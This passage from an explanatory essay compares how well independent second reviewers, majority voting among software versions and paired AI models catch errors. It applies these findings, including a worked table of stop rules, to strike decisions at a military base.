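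People alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9%. The partners worked separately, and the researchers combined their results afterwards. Two independent people who each found 39.8% of the targets would together have found about 64%. False alarms were rare, but pairs raised more of them, with an average of 3.0 over 320 pictures compared with 1.6 for people alone.

Every target was visible to anyone who searched the right spot carefully, and several participants found each one. The misses were therefore lapses, which a second search can correct. This result does not show how often two operators would catch an upstream fault that leaves no trace on the screen.

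Results with real mammograms are less consistent. In some of the studies Cymek reviews, a second reader slightly increased the number of cancers detected. In one, it made no difference, and in another, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found.

Majority voting among software versions can reduce failures even when the versions' failures overlap. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million tests, while groups of three averaged 131. Of the groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

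Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting worked well against unusual mistakes but badly against common ones such as the shared geometrical mistake. Groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum for any group, 419.

### What a useful second check needs

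The second reviewer needs different data. Before the Minab strike, people reviewed the building several times while the note that contradicted its record was in a separate tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A second reviewer at the base should at least have the original photograph, and preferably a picture from another angle or a thermal camera. Different data can help a reviewer catch a missed error, just as radar can detect a deer that a camera misses because it measures something else.

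A second reviewer that uses a different method can help even when the data are the same. The AI flagged the mistake about how DNA is copied that all 12 teaching experts had accepted, and a thirteenth expert might well have accepted it too. With models, the benefit depends on which ones are paired. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the failures of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped much less than those of pairs of weaker models, though still more than chance would predict.

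The second reviewer should usually judge before seeing the first verdict. In Cymek's second experiment with the noisy pictures, second inspectors saw the marks of a partner who seemed very reliable. These inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each picture, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the partner's marks stopped in the last quarter, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, so the marks had done little measurable harm in this task. But in an earlier experiment where people also had other tasks to do, second inspectors who saw the first verdict checked much less. Operators at a busy base are more like the people in that earlier experiment.

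A second reviewer who can't see the first verdict can't correct specific mistakes in it. The base could get both an independent judgment and a check on the first one by recording the second reviewer's own identification of the vehicle, then showing them the first reviewer's answer. Individual feedback on test faults would give both reviewers a reason to keep looking carefully.

Somebody needs the authority to stop the action when the reviews disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. The railway did not need to know which program was right, because stopping the trains was safe in either case. Stopping on disagreement is a more promising use of a second model than voting, because a vote can discard a correct minority answer, while one differing model is enough to trigger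 a stop.

At the base, stopping can be a mistake, because the vehicle may be a launcher. Suppose three reviewers share evidence that is available in 40% of cases. When it is available, each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of noticing it. Each also independently objects to 5% of correct recommendations.

| Who can stop the shot | Wrong recommendations stopped | Correct recommendations stopped |
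|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 39% | 14% |
| Any two of the three | 31% | 0.7% |

The base could use both rules. One objection would delay the shot, sound the shelter alarm and send a drone for another picture. Two objections would cancel the shot. The new picture matters most because it could reveal faults that none of the three reviewers had the evidence to notice.
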